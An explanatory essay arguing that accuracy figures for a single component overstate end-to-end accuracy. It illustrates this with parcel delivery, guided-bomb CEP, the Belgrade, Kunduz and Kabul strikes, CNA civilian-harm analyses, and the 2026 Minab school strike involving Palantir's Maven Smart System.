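# Why accuracy claims made for a component overstate the accuracy of the whole system

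## What an accuracy figure says, and what is inferred from it

An accuracy figure measures how often something got the right result in a test, or how close it came. Manufacturers publish such figures for missiles, fingerprint matchers, medical tests and language models, and buyers and regulators use them to judge how the product will perform in use. Often the test covers only one part of a larger system, and the result people care about also depends on the other parts. The whole system can then be much less accurate than the part that was tested.

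Suppose a courier truthfully advertises that it takes 99.9% of parcels to the address on the label, but 3% of labels are wrong because a customer mistyped the address or the seller's records are out of date. Of 100,000 parcels, 3,000 have the wrong address, and the courier misdelivers 97 of the other 97,000. The remaining 96,903, or about 96.9%, reach the right person. The customer therefore faces a failure rate of 3.1%, about thirty times the advertised one in a thousand. Cutting the courier's errors to a tenth would bring only 87 more parcels in 100,000 to the right person, while halving the number of wrong labels would bring about 1,500 more.

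The courier is a component, which is one part of a system whose performance can be measured separately. A missile, a piece of software or a human reviewer can also be a component. Components form a chain (engineers also say "pipeline") when each works on what the one before it delivers. The seller's address book is upstream of the courier, or earlier in the chain, and the recipient's front door is downstream. Clean-input accuracy is how often a component is right when its input is correct, which for the courier is 99.9%. End-to-end accuracy is how often the whole chain produces the outcome that matters, from the first input to the effect in the world, and here it is 96.9%. Both figures are correct. They differ because the courier counts a delivery to the address it was given as a success even when that address is wrong, and 2,997 of its 99,900 successes went to the wrong house.

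### Accuracy, reliability and safety

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes accuracy, reliability and safety, though everyday speech often treats them as the same thing. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (NIST, 2023), using definitions from international standards, defines accuracy as closeness to the true value and reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment.

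Two couriers can both score 99.9% and still differ in reliability. Imagine that one of them never finds the houses on a certain new estate and never misses anywhere else, while the other loses one parcel in a thousand at random. People on the estate can use a pick-up point. Nobody can plan around the random losses. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, put a number on this kind of difference. They run each task several times, find the share *p* of runs that succeed, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, and a task that comes out right half the time gets 0. So a system that solves nine tasks in ten every time, and never the tenth, has a consistency of 1. A system with a 90% chance on every task has, in the long run, a consistency of 0.8², or 0.64. Both have an accuracy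 of 90%. (A high consistency is no comfort by itself, since a system that fails everything every time also gets 1.)

Safety depends on more than reliability. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has worked on software and accidents for nearly 40 years, gives an example in a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM. Firing a gun in an empty desert is safer than firing it in a crowded mall, even though the gun is equally reliable in both places. Leveson also argues that an accident can happen when every component works as intended, usually because of how the components interact. On this view, showing that each part is safe in isolation does not show that the whole is safe. The parcels example cannot support a claim that strong, because at least one link in it, the label, had failed.

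### Five premises

The inference at issue runs like this. Someone learns that a component is right 99.9% of the time, concludes that the system around it is about as accurate, and decides to rely on the system. The conclusion does not follow from the figure alone. It needs five premises, which people seldom state:

1. The score measures the outcome that matters.
2. The other links in the chain rarely fail.
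3. The inputs in use resemble those in the test.
4. The error rate stays tolerable over the number of cases handled.
5. Someone or something catches the remaining errors before they do harm.

Readers can easily miss that a score measures the wrong outcome, because the descriptions of the two outcomes sound alike. For example, "delivered to the address on the label" can pass for "delivered". Likewise, the published accuracy of a guided missile is a distance from its aim point, which may not be where the intended target is. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), an audit of the standard tests, or benchmarks, that developers run on AI models, describes a subtler case. A model that declines to answer on one run and answers on the next can get the same accuracy score as a model that answers consistently. An organisation that needs the same safeguards to apply every time cannot tell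 from the score whether they will.

The parcels went astray because another part of the system failed. If every label had been right, delivery to the address would have been as good a measure as delivery to the person. The same thing happens in software. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a technical review of AI systems that write programs, finds that many failures that look like the model's fault begin elsewhere in the system, and that improving one layer often doesn't improve the finished task. A component's high score can therefore lead people to trust the whole system, and then to blame the component when the system does badly.

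A component can also become less accurate when its inputs are correct but unfamiliar. A courier who scores 99.9% in a city of numbered streets may do much worse among farms that have names and no numbers, even if every label is right. Accuracy on clean inputs therefore depends on the kind of input as well as the component, and it can drop when the input changes even if the component doesn't. For this reason, NIST asks testers to pair every accuracy measurement with a realistic test set that represents the conditions of expected use. Leveson gives the example of the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software, which was safe in that rocket but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5. How people access an AI model can also matter. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* points out that testers often reach a model through a programming interface that ordinary users never use,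 and that access to web search changes what the model produces.

The number of errors also depends on volume. If one parcel in a thousand is lost, a shop that sends a thousand parcels a year loses one a year, while a carrier that moves a million a day loses a thousand a day. Whether that error rate is tolerable depends on the contents too, but a missing scarf and a missing box of insulin count as the same error in the courier's statistics. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the harm done by a system that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically in the remaining 1%.

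How much inaccuracy a system can tolerate depends heavily on whether someone or something catches its errors. If a neighbour brings round a misdelivered parcel, for example, the parcel is delayed rather than lost. Rabanser and colleagues judge that when an AI system gets nine tasks in ten right and nobody can predict which ones it will get wrong, it may still help a person who reviews its work, but it would be unacceptable without that review. A check can even make the whole system better than its parts. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that a quite imperfect AI can make a laboratory safer by monitoring the people who work there, provided it does not make the same mistakes they do. People get tired, overlook what they are not looking for, and grow used to hazards, and a machine may make different mistakes.

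A component's accuracy figure applies to the whole system if the score measures the right outcome, the other steps work, and the inputs are familiar. Whether that accuracy is good enough depends on how many cases the system handles and how errors are checked. Not every premise has to hold perfectly, because a good check can make up for a weak step. Confidence in the system then comes from the check and has little to do with the component's score.

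Sometimes all five do hold, as they can for a bank branch's coin-counting machine that miscounts one coin in 10,000. The customer wants a correct count of the money in a jar, which is what the maker tested. The customer just tips the coins in and reads the total, so there are few other steps where errors could arise. The coins are the same sorts that the maker used. A jar of 500 will come out wrong about one time in twenty, nearly always by a single coin, which few people would mind. If the machine goes badly wrong, the branch will notice when it balances its books that evening. It is reasonable here to treat the maker's figure as the accuracy of the whole system, mainly because the machine is nearly the whole system.

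### AI models, AI agents and model-level claims

In artificial intelligence, the component with the published score is usually a model, a program that has learned patterns from large amounts of data and uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A language model works mainly with text. Most people use models only as parts of larger systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Similarly, according to Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, models are essential components of AI systems but need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems themselves.

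An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and memory that carries out a task over many steps. It might search a firm's records, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. The term has no legal definition, as the European Commission notes, but an agent will typically count as an AI system containing a general-purpose model. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes an agent that diagnoses faults in a fleet of vehicles. A planner, often a language model, proposes what to do. Other parts choose the tool, check each command before it runs, store a record of earlier steps, compare the plan with known hazards, and stop the process when it reaches a limit. Nowaczyk argues that reliability comes first from how such parts fit together, and that even the best model will behave inconsistently without them.

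A model-level claim is a statement about a model's accuracy or safety based on tests of the model, rather than of the product or workplace in which people use it. An example is "This model answers 95% of medical examination questions correctly." A hospital would be wrong to infer from this that 95% of its patients will get the right advice, because the examination did not test how the model is used in the hospital.

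It is hard to avoid reading a component's accuracy as the system's when no other figure is available. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed public documents for 30 prominent agents, as of the end of 2025, for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Only four agents had their own system card (a developer's report on tests and risks), and the developers of 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Unpublished tests may exist, since the survey covered public information and most companies did not give a substantive reply, but buyers cannot use those tests. Staufer and colleagues warn of "false assurance from model-only documentation".

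### Why makers report figures for the part

Component figures are mostly honest, and makers have good reasons to publish them. The courier can track its own vans but cannot see the seller's address book. An end-to-end figure would make the courier responsible for errors in other people's records and would change with every client. A test of the courier alone is repeatable, and sellers can use it to compare couriers.

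The makers of AI models are in much the same position, to a greater degree. Safety engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) contrast this with safety work on the most advanced language models, which typically covers matters beyond any specific application, such as whether a model might evade human control. A company that sells one model to thousands of businesses could hardly test every use they will find for it. Staufer and colleagues describe the resulting split in HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses set up their own agents using OpenAI's models. HubSpot cannot anticipate every setting in which its customers will use an agent, and the customers cannot inspect the underlying model, so neither could work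 out an accuracy figure for the whole system alone.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024) that people keep treating safety as a property of models because it would be convenient for everyone if it were. Companies could settle whether a model was safe enough to release, and after an accident it would be fairly clear who was liable. With a few exceptions, they argue, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without specifying where and how people will use it. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures do belong in the model. That seems right, but a developer can put a safeguard in the right place without knowing how safe the finished product is.

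Companies can also use the distinction between a component and the whole system as a legal defence. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes the case of Clearview AI, a US company whose facial recognition system drew on up to three billion images. When regulators argued that the system violated privacy rights, Clearview replied that its algorithm was neutral and was a separate component from its database of facial data. The company continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, mainly because their privacy laws differ.

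## Hitting the aim point and hitting the right target

The usual accuracy figure for a bomb or missile is its circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of the shots land. The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) is a tail kit that turns an unguided bomb into one that steers by satellite navigation. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Joint Direct Attack Munition GBU-31/32/38*, a bomb with this kit has a CEP of 5 metres or less when it can receive GPS signals. Without them, the CEP is 30 metres or less for flights of up to 100 seconds.

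Official accuracy figures for the Joint Direct Attack Munition differ. Minot Air Force Base's *Joint Direct Attack Munitions GBU 31/32/38* gives a CEP of 13 metres or less with GPS. Crews dropped more than 450 of the bombs in trials in 1998 and 1999, and the U.S. Air Force recorded an accuracy of 9.6 metres and a reliability of 95%.

A CEP (circular error probable) is the radius within which half the shots land, and it does not specify how far off the other half land. If the shots scatter evenly around the aim point in a bell-shaped pattern, the share landing within *k* times the CEP is 1 − 0.5^(*k*²). A bomb with a CEP of 5 metres would land within 10 metres about 94% of the time and within 15 metres about 99.8% of the time. The formula does not cover a bomb with a jammed fin, which may land far outside this pattern.

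A JDAM's aim point is the set of coordinates loaded into it. Target location error is the distance between those coordinates and the true position of the intended target. For example, an analyst who reads a position off a satellite image might be off by 10 metres.

The bomb's error and the analyst's error do not simply add up, because they often point in different directions. If the coordinates are 10 metres too far south and the bomb lands 5 metres north of them, it ends up 5 metres from the target. If it lands 5 metres south of them, it ends up 15 metres away. When the two errors have nothing to do with each other, they cancel as often as they reinforce, and over many strikes the squares of the distances add. Typical errors of 5 and 10 metres therefore combine to √(5² + 10²) = √125, or about 11.2 metres. (For CEPs this is exact if both errors follow the bell-shaped pattern.)

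With a location error of 10 metres, a bomb with a CEP of 5 metres lands within 5 metres of the target only about 13% of the time. Halving the bomb's error would reduce the combined CEP from 11.2 metres to 10.3, while halving the location error would reduce it to 7.1.

Neither the CEP nor the usual estimate of location error includes misidentification, which means taking a person or object for something it is not. An analyst can mistake an office block for a barracks and still measure its position to the metre. If the bomb then hits the middle of the roof, the strike counts as accurate.

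Suppose, using invented figures, that analysts misidentify 5% of targets and that 98% of weapons hit the aim point, regardless of what is there. Of 1,000 strikes, 50 are aimed at the wrong target. The other 950 are aimed at the right one and 931 of them hit it, so 93.1% of all strikes hit the right target. Halving the weapon's misses raises that to about 94.1%, while halving the misidentifications raises it to about 95.6%. A weapon that never missed would still hit the right target in only 95% of strikes, and it would hit all 50 wrong targets instead of 49.

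### Belgrade, Kunduz and Kabul

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring 20 embassy staff. Three senior US officials explained the strike over the next few weeks. The diplomat Thomas Pickering addressed the Chinese government in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999). CIA director George Tenet testified to Congress in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), as did deputy defence secretary John Hamre in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (1999).

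The CIA had meant to propose the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency as a target. It had the street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but a guided bomb needs coordinates, and none of the three available maps showed the building. As Pickering described it, an intelligence officer found three known buildings about a mile to the east, drew parallel lines from their addresses across to Bulevar Umetnosti, and wrongly assumed that the house numbers ran the same way on both sets of streets. The officer therefore picked the embassy's location, about 300 metres from the real headquarters. Soldiers learn this method to find their rough position in the field, and it isn't precise enough for targeting a bomb.

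Several checks then failed to catch the error. The military's databases, including its list of buildings not to attack, still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996, some four miles away. The databases had not been compiled independently, so the same outdated address appeared in each. Reviewers in Europe compared the target's coordinates with a database entry that an analyst had made from the same information, which Tenet called a circular process. Nobody asked how the officer had located the building. Pickering said this was partly because many earlier locations had been correct, which had given everyone confidence in the procedure.

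One intelligence officer, who was not working on the target, remembered that the agency's headquarters stood a block away. The officer telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike and that evening found information that supported the officer's doubt, but left for training without managing to pass it on. When the officer reached Naples again, the bomber was already on its way.

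A B-2 dropped five 2,000-pound JDAMs, and Pickering said, "Our weapons hit the target they were aimed at." The bombs damaged no other building in the immediate vicinity. Hamre found nothing in the execution of the strike that had contributed to the accident.

The target location error in Belgrade was by definition about 300 metres, even though the coordinates were accurate for the building the officer had chosen. A figure for the ordinary scatter of coordinates would not have indicated an error of this kind. With a combined CEP of 11.2 metres, the formula above puts the odds of landing 300 metres or more away at one in 2^720, a number with 217 digits.

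China never fully accepted the American account. The Independent reported that China preferred to believe the United States had targeted the embassy deliberately because it suspected China of passing intelligence to the Serbs. A CIA spokesman rejected this, citing two internal reviews. If China were right, the Belgrade strike would not be a case of misidentification.

Hamre told Congress that the system for locating targets had "worked well for 99.9 percent of the targets". He knew of only one failure of that system among more than 900 targets, so the figure is fair for that step. But it covers only that step, and he counted 30 cases of unintended damage in the whole campaign. In ten of them the weapon hit the intended target and killed civilians who were there, as when a passenger train reached a railway bridge at the same moment as the bomb. People had identified the wrong target in three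 cases, hardware had failed in two, and one was the embassy bombing. Investigators had not yet settled the cause of the remaining 14. Hardware therefore accounted for two of the 16 cases with a known cause, although that share could change a good deal once the other 14 were explained.

Early on 3 October 2015 an American AC-130, a gunship that circles its target while firing, attacked a trauma hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan. Médecins Sans Frontières (2016), the medical charity that ran the hospital, put the dead at 42, including 14 of its staff. The crew had been looking for a Taliban-controlled building about 400 metres away and had the correct coordinates for it. CENTCOM (2016), the US command responsible for the region, published its investigation the following April.

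Texas Public Radio (2016) quoted the investigators' main findings. Afghan forces passed the right coordinates to American troops on the ground, and a controller relayed them to the aircraft. General Joseph Votel, then head of the command, said the gunship had moved several miles away after someone fired a missile at it. From that distance, the coordinates led the aircraft's system to an open field. The crew then searched by eye for a building matching a description they heard over the radio, and chose the hospital. One crew member warned that it might be the wrong target and pointed out another building.

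The hospital was also on the list of places not to attack. CENTCOM confirmed that the charity had given the right coordinates to several US officials and that staff had entered them correctly. The crew never saw the list. According to Votel, they had taken off 69 minutes early, before they could receive it, and the radio that might have delivered it in flight then failed. An audit would have shown that the hospital's entry was correct, and a test of the guns would have shown that their aim was accurate. The attack went wrong because the correct information did not reach the crew, who then relied on a description that fitted two buildings.

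In August 2021 a US drone struck a car in Kabul, and American officials announced that the strike had destroyed a vehicle full of bombs. Khan (2021) recalls in the New York Times that the paper's reporters found it had instead killed ten members of one Afghan family. The missile had hit the car, and the error was in judging what the car carried. A military spokesman, Captain Bill Urban, later cited the strike when he acknowledged that confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as supporting what one already believes, was a real concern.

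In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, use the Kabul strike as a test case for software that might prevent such errors. They propose, among other aids, an alarm for people entering the target area and a warning that the vehicle being tracked is no longer the original one. They think several of their proposals might have helped in Kabul. A more accurate missile would not have helped, because the missile was already accurate enough to hit the car.

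### How often the weapon is the cause

Three famous disasters don't show how common each kind of failure is. The largest attempt to measure this is CNA's analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. Using a method they developed on cases of friendly fire, CNA's analysts reconstruct incidents from military records and outside accounts, then look for patterns across them. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* reports that every incident followed at least one of 12 pathways, which fall into five groups. CNA did not examine whether a smaller CEP would help with each, so the last column below is an inference from what a CEP measures.

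| What went wrong | Pathways | Would a smaller CEP help? |
|---|---|---|
| Forces took civilians for a threat | Their behaviour, their appearance, or another sign such as an electronic signal (3) | No |
| Forces had good information about a real threat but attached it to the wrong place or people | Wrong association (1) | No |
| Forces expected harm to civilians near a real target and accepted it | Accepted harm (1) | Sometimes, if it allows a smaller warhead |
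| Forces did not know that civilians were near a real target | Missed in planning, arrived after planning, missed in a fast-moving operation, or walked in around the time of the attack (4) | Rarely |
| The attack had effects that nobody expected | The weapon missed, it damaged something next door, or it set off other explosives (3) | Yes for a miss, perhaps for damage next door, no for other explosives |

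The pathways are not equally common. Lewis and Ilachinski found that misidentification played a role in about half of the incidents in Afghanistan. This surprised the forces there, which had assumed that they were attacking real enemies and hurting bystanders. Between 2006 and 2008 they took steps to reduce the harm based on that assumption, but incidents kept rising. After analysts identified the actual causes in 2009, commanders changed their orders, and civilian casualties fell by 20% within a year. Other changes in the war could also explain the drop, but it is what one would expect if the earlier steps had addressed the wrong cause.

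CNA's *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2024) points out that a force that attacks civilians by mistake may also leave the real enemy unharmed. Protecting civilians and defeating the enemy can therefore go together. CNA's analysts compared special operations in Afghanistan over several years and found that the rate of civilian harm fell while the rate of successful missions rose.

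Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a paper by Lewis for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, had already named misidentification as the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan and described weapon malfunctions as much less frequent. The agreement adds little evidence because the two works share an author and draw on much of the same research.

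The share for guided bombs alone could be quite different from CNA's figure of about one half, because the incidents include shootings by soldiers at checkpoints, where a driver who fails to see a warning can look like an attacker. All the incidents also come from campaigns against insurgents and terrorists rather than a war between large armies. To see whether this mattered, CNA looked at friendly fire in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and in exercises that simulated intense combat, and found that the errors had much in common with those that harmed civilians.

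Misidentification's share of harmful incidents also differs from its share of all strikes. In the invented example above, weapons hit 49 wrong targets and missed 19 right ones. If each of those 68 strikes harmed civilians and no others did, misidentification would account for 72% of the harmful incidents, although analysts had misidentified only 5% of the targets. CNA's figure is evidence about which step to fix. Working out how often a strike hits the right target would also require data on all the strikes that harmed no civilians.

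Khan instead started from the Pentagon's assessments of reported civilian casualties. Through information requests and lawsuits, the New York Times obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 such assessments, covering air strikes in Iraq and Syria from September 2014 to January 2018. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, meaning that the strike had more likely than not caused civilian casualties. Reporters visited the sites of 60 of those cases and about three dozen others. At 35 of the credible ones, they found both the exact point of impact and people who had been there.

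According to the Pentagon's records, misidentification played a part in only 4% of cases. At the sites the reporters visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. Haste does not seem to explain it, since misidentification was just as frequent in strikes planned far in advance. Failure to notice civilians was more common still. It was a factor in a fifth of the Pentagon's cases and 37% of the credible cases that the reporters visited, where it accounted for nearly three quarters of the deaths and injuries. (One strike can fall into several categories.)

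The assessors had little chance of discovering a misidentification because they relied mostly on aerial video, often filmed for the same people who had misjudged the target. In the 1,311 assessments, they had interviewed witnesses or survivors only twice. In January 2017, a planned strike on a supposed headquarters for foreign fighters in Mosul hit civilian homes and killed 16 people. A nearby house that fighters did use was untouched. The assessors saw no dead civilians in their 82 seconds of footage and rejected the report of civilian deaths. Until the Pentagon acknowledged the deaths in 2020, the official record was of an accurate strike that had harmed no civilians.

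*U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), a study required by Congress, also found that civilian harm is inherently difficult to detect in air campaigns. It cites a military review in which reports from outside the armed forces accounted for 58% of the civilian casualties the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. Lewis, a co-author of the study, had argued in a dissenting footnote to that review that, with few troops on the ground, the military was likely to undercount misidentifications in particular.

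So the Pentagon's 4% is probably too low. The Times's 17% is not a firm estimate for the whole campaign either, because the paper had fewer than half of the assessments and its reporters did not pick sites at random. CNA's figure of one half comes mainly from another war, with far more soldiers on the ground. We therefore can't tell from these three figures how common misidentification is. The sources agree more closely about the accuracy of the weapons. Even Khan, whose long article condemns the air war, writes that America's precision bombs hit their targets "with near-unerring accuracy".

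There are exceptions. In April 2016 the military reported that it had killed Neil Prakash, an Australian recruiter for the Islamic State, in a strike on a house in Mosul. The Pentagon's records list it among the strikes in which the weapon missed, for reasons the censors blacked out. Four civilians died. Prakash survived and was arrested at the Turkish border months later.

### Whether precision reduces civilian harm

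When the target is the right one, a small CEP greatly reduces the danger to people around it. By the formula above, an unguided bomb with a CEP of 100 metres has a 0.7% chance of landing within 10 metres of the aim point. A crew would have to drop 333 of them for a 90% chance of getting at least one that close, and nearly all of them would hit something else. A single bomb with a CEP of 5 metres has a 94% chance of landing within the same distance.

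Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis credits precise weapons, along with better ways of choosing targets and predicting damage, with lower relative numbers of civilian casualties than in past operations. Hamre told Congress that fifty years earlier the United States could not have distinguished embassies from legitimate targets in a bombing campaign, so it had warned everyone and gone ahead with the bombing. Even in Belgrade, where the target was the wrong building, precision spared the neighbouring ones. An unguided raid on the same address might well have killed people several streets away.

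These comparisons concern the harm per strike. Total harm also depends on how many strikes there are and where they take place. If better weapons halve the harm per strike but commanders order three times as many strikes, total harm rises by half. Lewis believes something like this has happened. He told Khan in an interview that the military uses its new weapons "so we can make attacks that maybe we couldn't do before", not to lower the risk to civilians.

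In 2015, American planners wanted to destroy a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The Dutch air force, which was to drop the bombs, would fly only missions with no expected civilian deaths. According to Khan, specialists changed their choice of munitions until their model predicted none. The planners did not know that displaced families had moved into empty buildings around the factory, and the explosives inside it sent a visible shock wave more than 750 feet from the target. As many as 70 people died. The planners had gone ahead because the model predicted that the chosen weapons would not kill civilians, but the model did not account for the families or the full force of the explosives.

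In Mosul in 2016, by contrast, a bomb aimed at one car hit three cars and killed three civilians, partly because the officer in charge was saving more precise weapons for other attacks. Those civilians might have lived if precise weapons had been more plentiful.

Lewis's claim about the total is much harder to test than either of these cases. American forces carried out more than 50,000 air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan over about five years, and nobody knows how many of those strikes commanders would have refused if their weapons had been less accurate, or what they would have done instead. Some of the strikes replaced ground fighting, which kills civilians too. The argument shows that a smaller CEP need not mean fewer deaths overall, and Hawija shows how that can happen, but the argument doesn't establish that precision has made war deadlier for civilians.

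Supporters of drones often described them as unusually precise. Common Dreams (2013) reported that Lewis studied military data on air strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011 and found a much worse rate of civilian casualties from drones than the Obama administration had suggested. Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, took the findings as evidence that drones had been less discriminating than piloted aircraft. It pointed out that drones carry the same guided weapons and targeting equipment as the aircraft they replace, but their crews have a narrow field of view and rely on a satellite link that lowers the picture quality and adds a delay. It argued that how people used the weapons mattered more than the equipment or the crews' view.

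If the weapons were the same, something else about drone strikes must explain the difference. The poorer view is one possible explanation. Another is that commanders may have sent drones after people who were harder to identify, in which case piloted aircraft might have done just as badly with the same targets. Lewis's figures cover one year in one country. Outsiders also could not check whether the two kinds of aircraft had been doing comparable work, because the underlying data were classified, as emptywheel's *Researcher Exposes Government, Military Lies About Civilian Drone Deaths in Afghanistan* notes.

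## AI in the targeting chain: the Minab school strike and the Somalia record

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the south-eastern city of Minab. More than 150 people died, most of them children. As in Belgrade, the United States appears to have aimed accurate weapons at the wrong building because of old information. By 2026, however, the military was also using AI software to prepare targets, and people have argued since the strike about whether the software was to blame. The case is a hard test of the second premise, that the other links in the chain rarely fail.

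### How a school stayed on the target list

The school, Shajareh Tayyebeh, occupied a building that had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The New York Times (2026) dated the building's separation from the base to between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images show that a fence went up, watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. A Bloomberg investigation, summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), dated the end of the building work to 2017. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published by the news site Semafor, noted that the school could be found online, even through a search of Iranian business listings.

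An American intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays reporting by the Los Angeles Times. The analyst recorded it in a digital tool that had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Other people reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

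The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database, supplies "target coding", a label for what each site is. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that the old entry still labeled the school a military target when it reached Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Officers there reportedly drew up coordinates from this data without comparing it with current images, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike.

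An order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. That rate doesn't measure how long anyone spent on the school, since the compound had probably been on a list for years. But Erfan reports that staff had much less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts.

They also had fewer colleagues whose job was to protect civilians. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten to one, and no civilian-harm staff reviewed the Minab site. Wes Bryant, a former official at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told the Associated Press that the cuts had stopped the centre's work on updating the lists of places not to attack. Bryant adds in The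 Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* that officials knew the list was out of date before the cuts.

On the morning of the strike, bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40, and teachers in Minab called parents and asked them to collect their children early. State media announced at 10:15 that all schools were closing. The missiles, which were Tomahawks, long-range cruise missiles that the US Navy fires from ships, struck between 10:00 and 10:45. Erfan counts two at the school, Just Security counts three at the compound, and the Associated Press could not establish how many hit the school itself.

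None of these accounts suggests that a missile strayed. The Washington Post's sources, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), thought the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list. If the list included the school building as a military site, the missiles hit their assigned target, and a Tomahawk with half the CEP would have hit the school too.

Counts of the dead run from 155 to 182. Iranian state media first reported about 150 deaths, then 168. At one point they reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died, according to Egypt Independent. Middle East Eye's *Iran revises Minab school bombing death toll to 155* reports that they later lowered the total to 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacist. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian harm in war, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123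 children, and thinks the full toll is no higher than 168. The Airwars count deserves the most weight because it rests on individual names, though its researchers had to work from outside Iran.

### What the Maven Smart System does

Project Maven began as a Pentagon programme in computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. Engineers trained the software on large amounts of drone footage to pick out people and vehicles. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn*, written for Airwars, that Google was the first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests about its involvement, and that the data company Palantir replaced it.

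Palantir's Maven Smart System does much more than recognise objects. It brings together satellite images, radar, drone video and written intelligence on one screen, where staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. It can suggest targets and help staff rank them and work out the fuel and munitions for an attack. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, scan and summarise documents for it. Albergotti writes that the system condenses hours or days of work into minutes. According to The Decoder, Maven with Claude built in suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. It is not publicly known whether the school was among them.

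Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said that the AI in the system mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets. A naval base is fixed and known, so it would have been on a target list that the military had built up over decades, and human reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike. If they had noticed something odd, they would normally have asked for computer vision to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. So the software best able to detect a new wall ran only after a person had become suspicious. Nobody outside the investigation knows whether anyone asked for such a comparison in Minab.

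Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, and fewer than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software has probably changed since. These figures would not explain what happened in Minab, because they measure how well the software recognises things in pictures, and the error there was in a written record of what a building was for. Perfect object recognition would have made no difference unless someone had set the software to compare the record with the picture.

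The software can also be right when the attack is wrong. In 2019, American special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi reports that one of the men inside, a farm labourer called Barakat, said friends were driving him home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat was telling the truth, a test of Maven's detection would still have counted this one as correct, because there was a vehicle on the road.

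### Whose job it was to notice

Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had been at fault.

Both sides may well be sincere. A hurried officer could easily assume that a system combining satellite images and intelligence records would detect when the two disagree. But if Palantir's description is right, those staff were relying on a check that the company had never promised to provide.

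After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inaccuracies that human reviewers have missed. Erfan interprets this as fixing the gap that led to the strike. The new features show that such a check was technically possible, but not that the earlier version was supposed to include one, since companies often add what their customers turn out to need.

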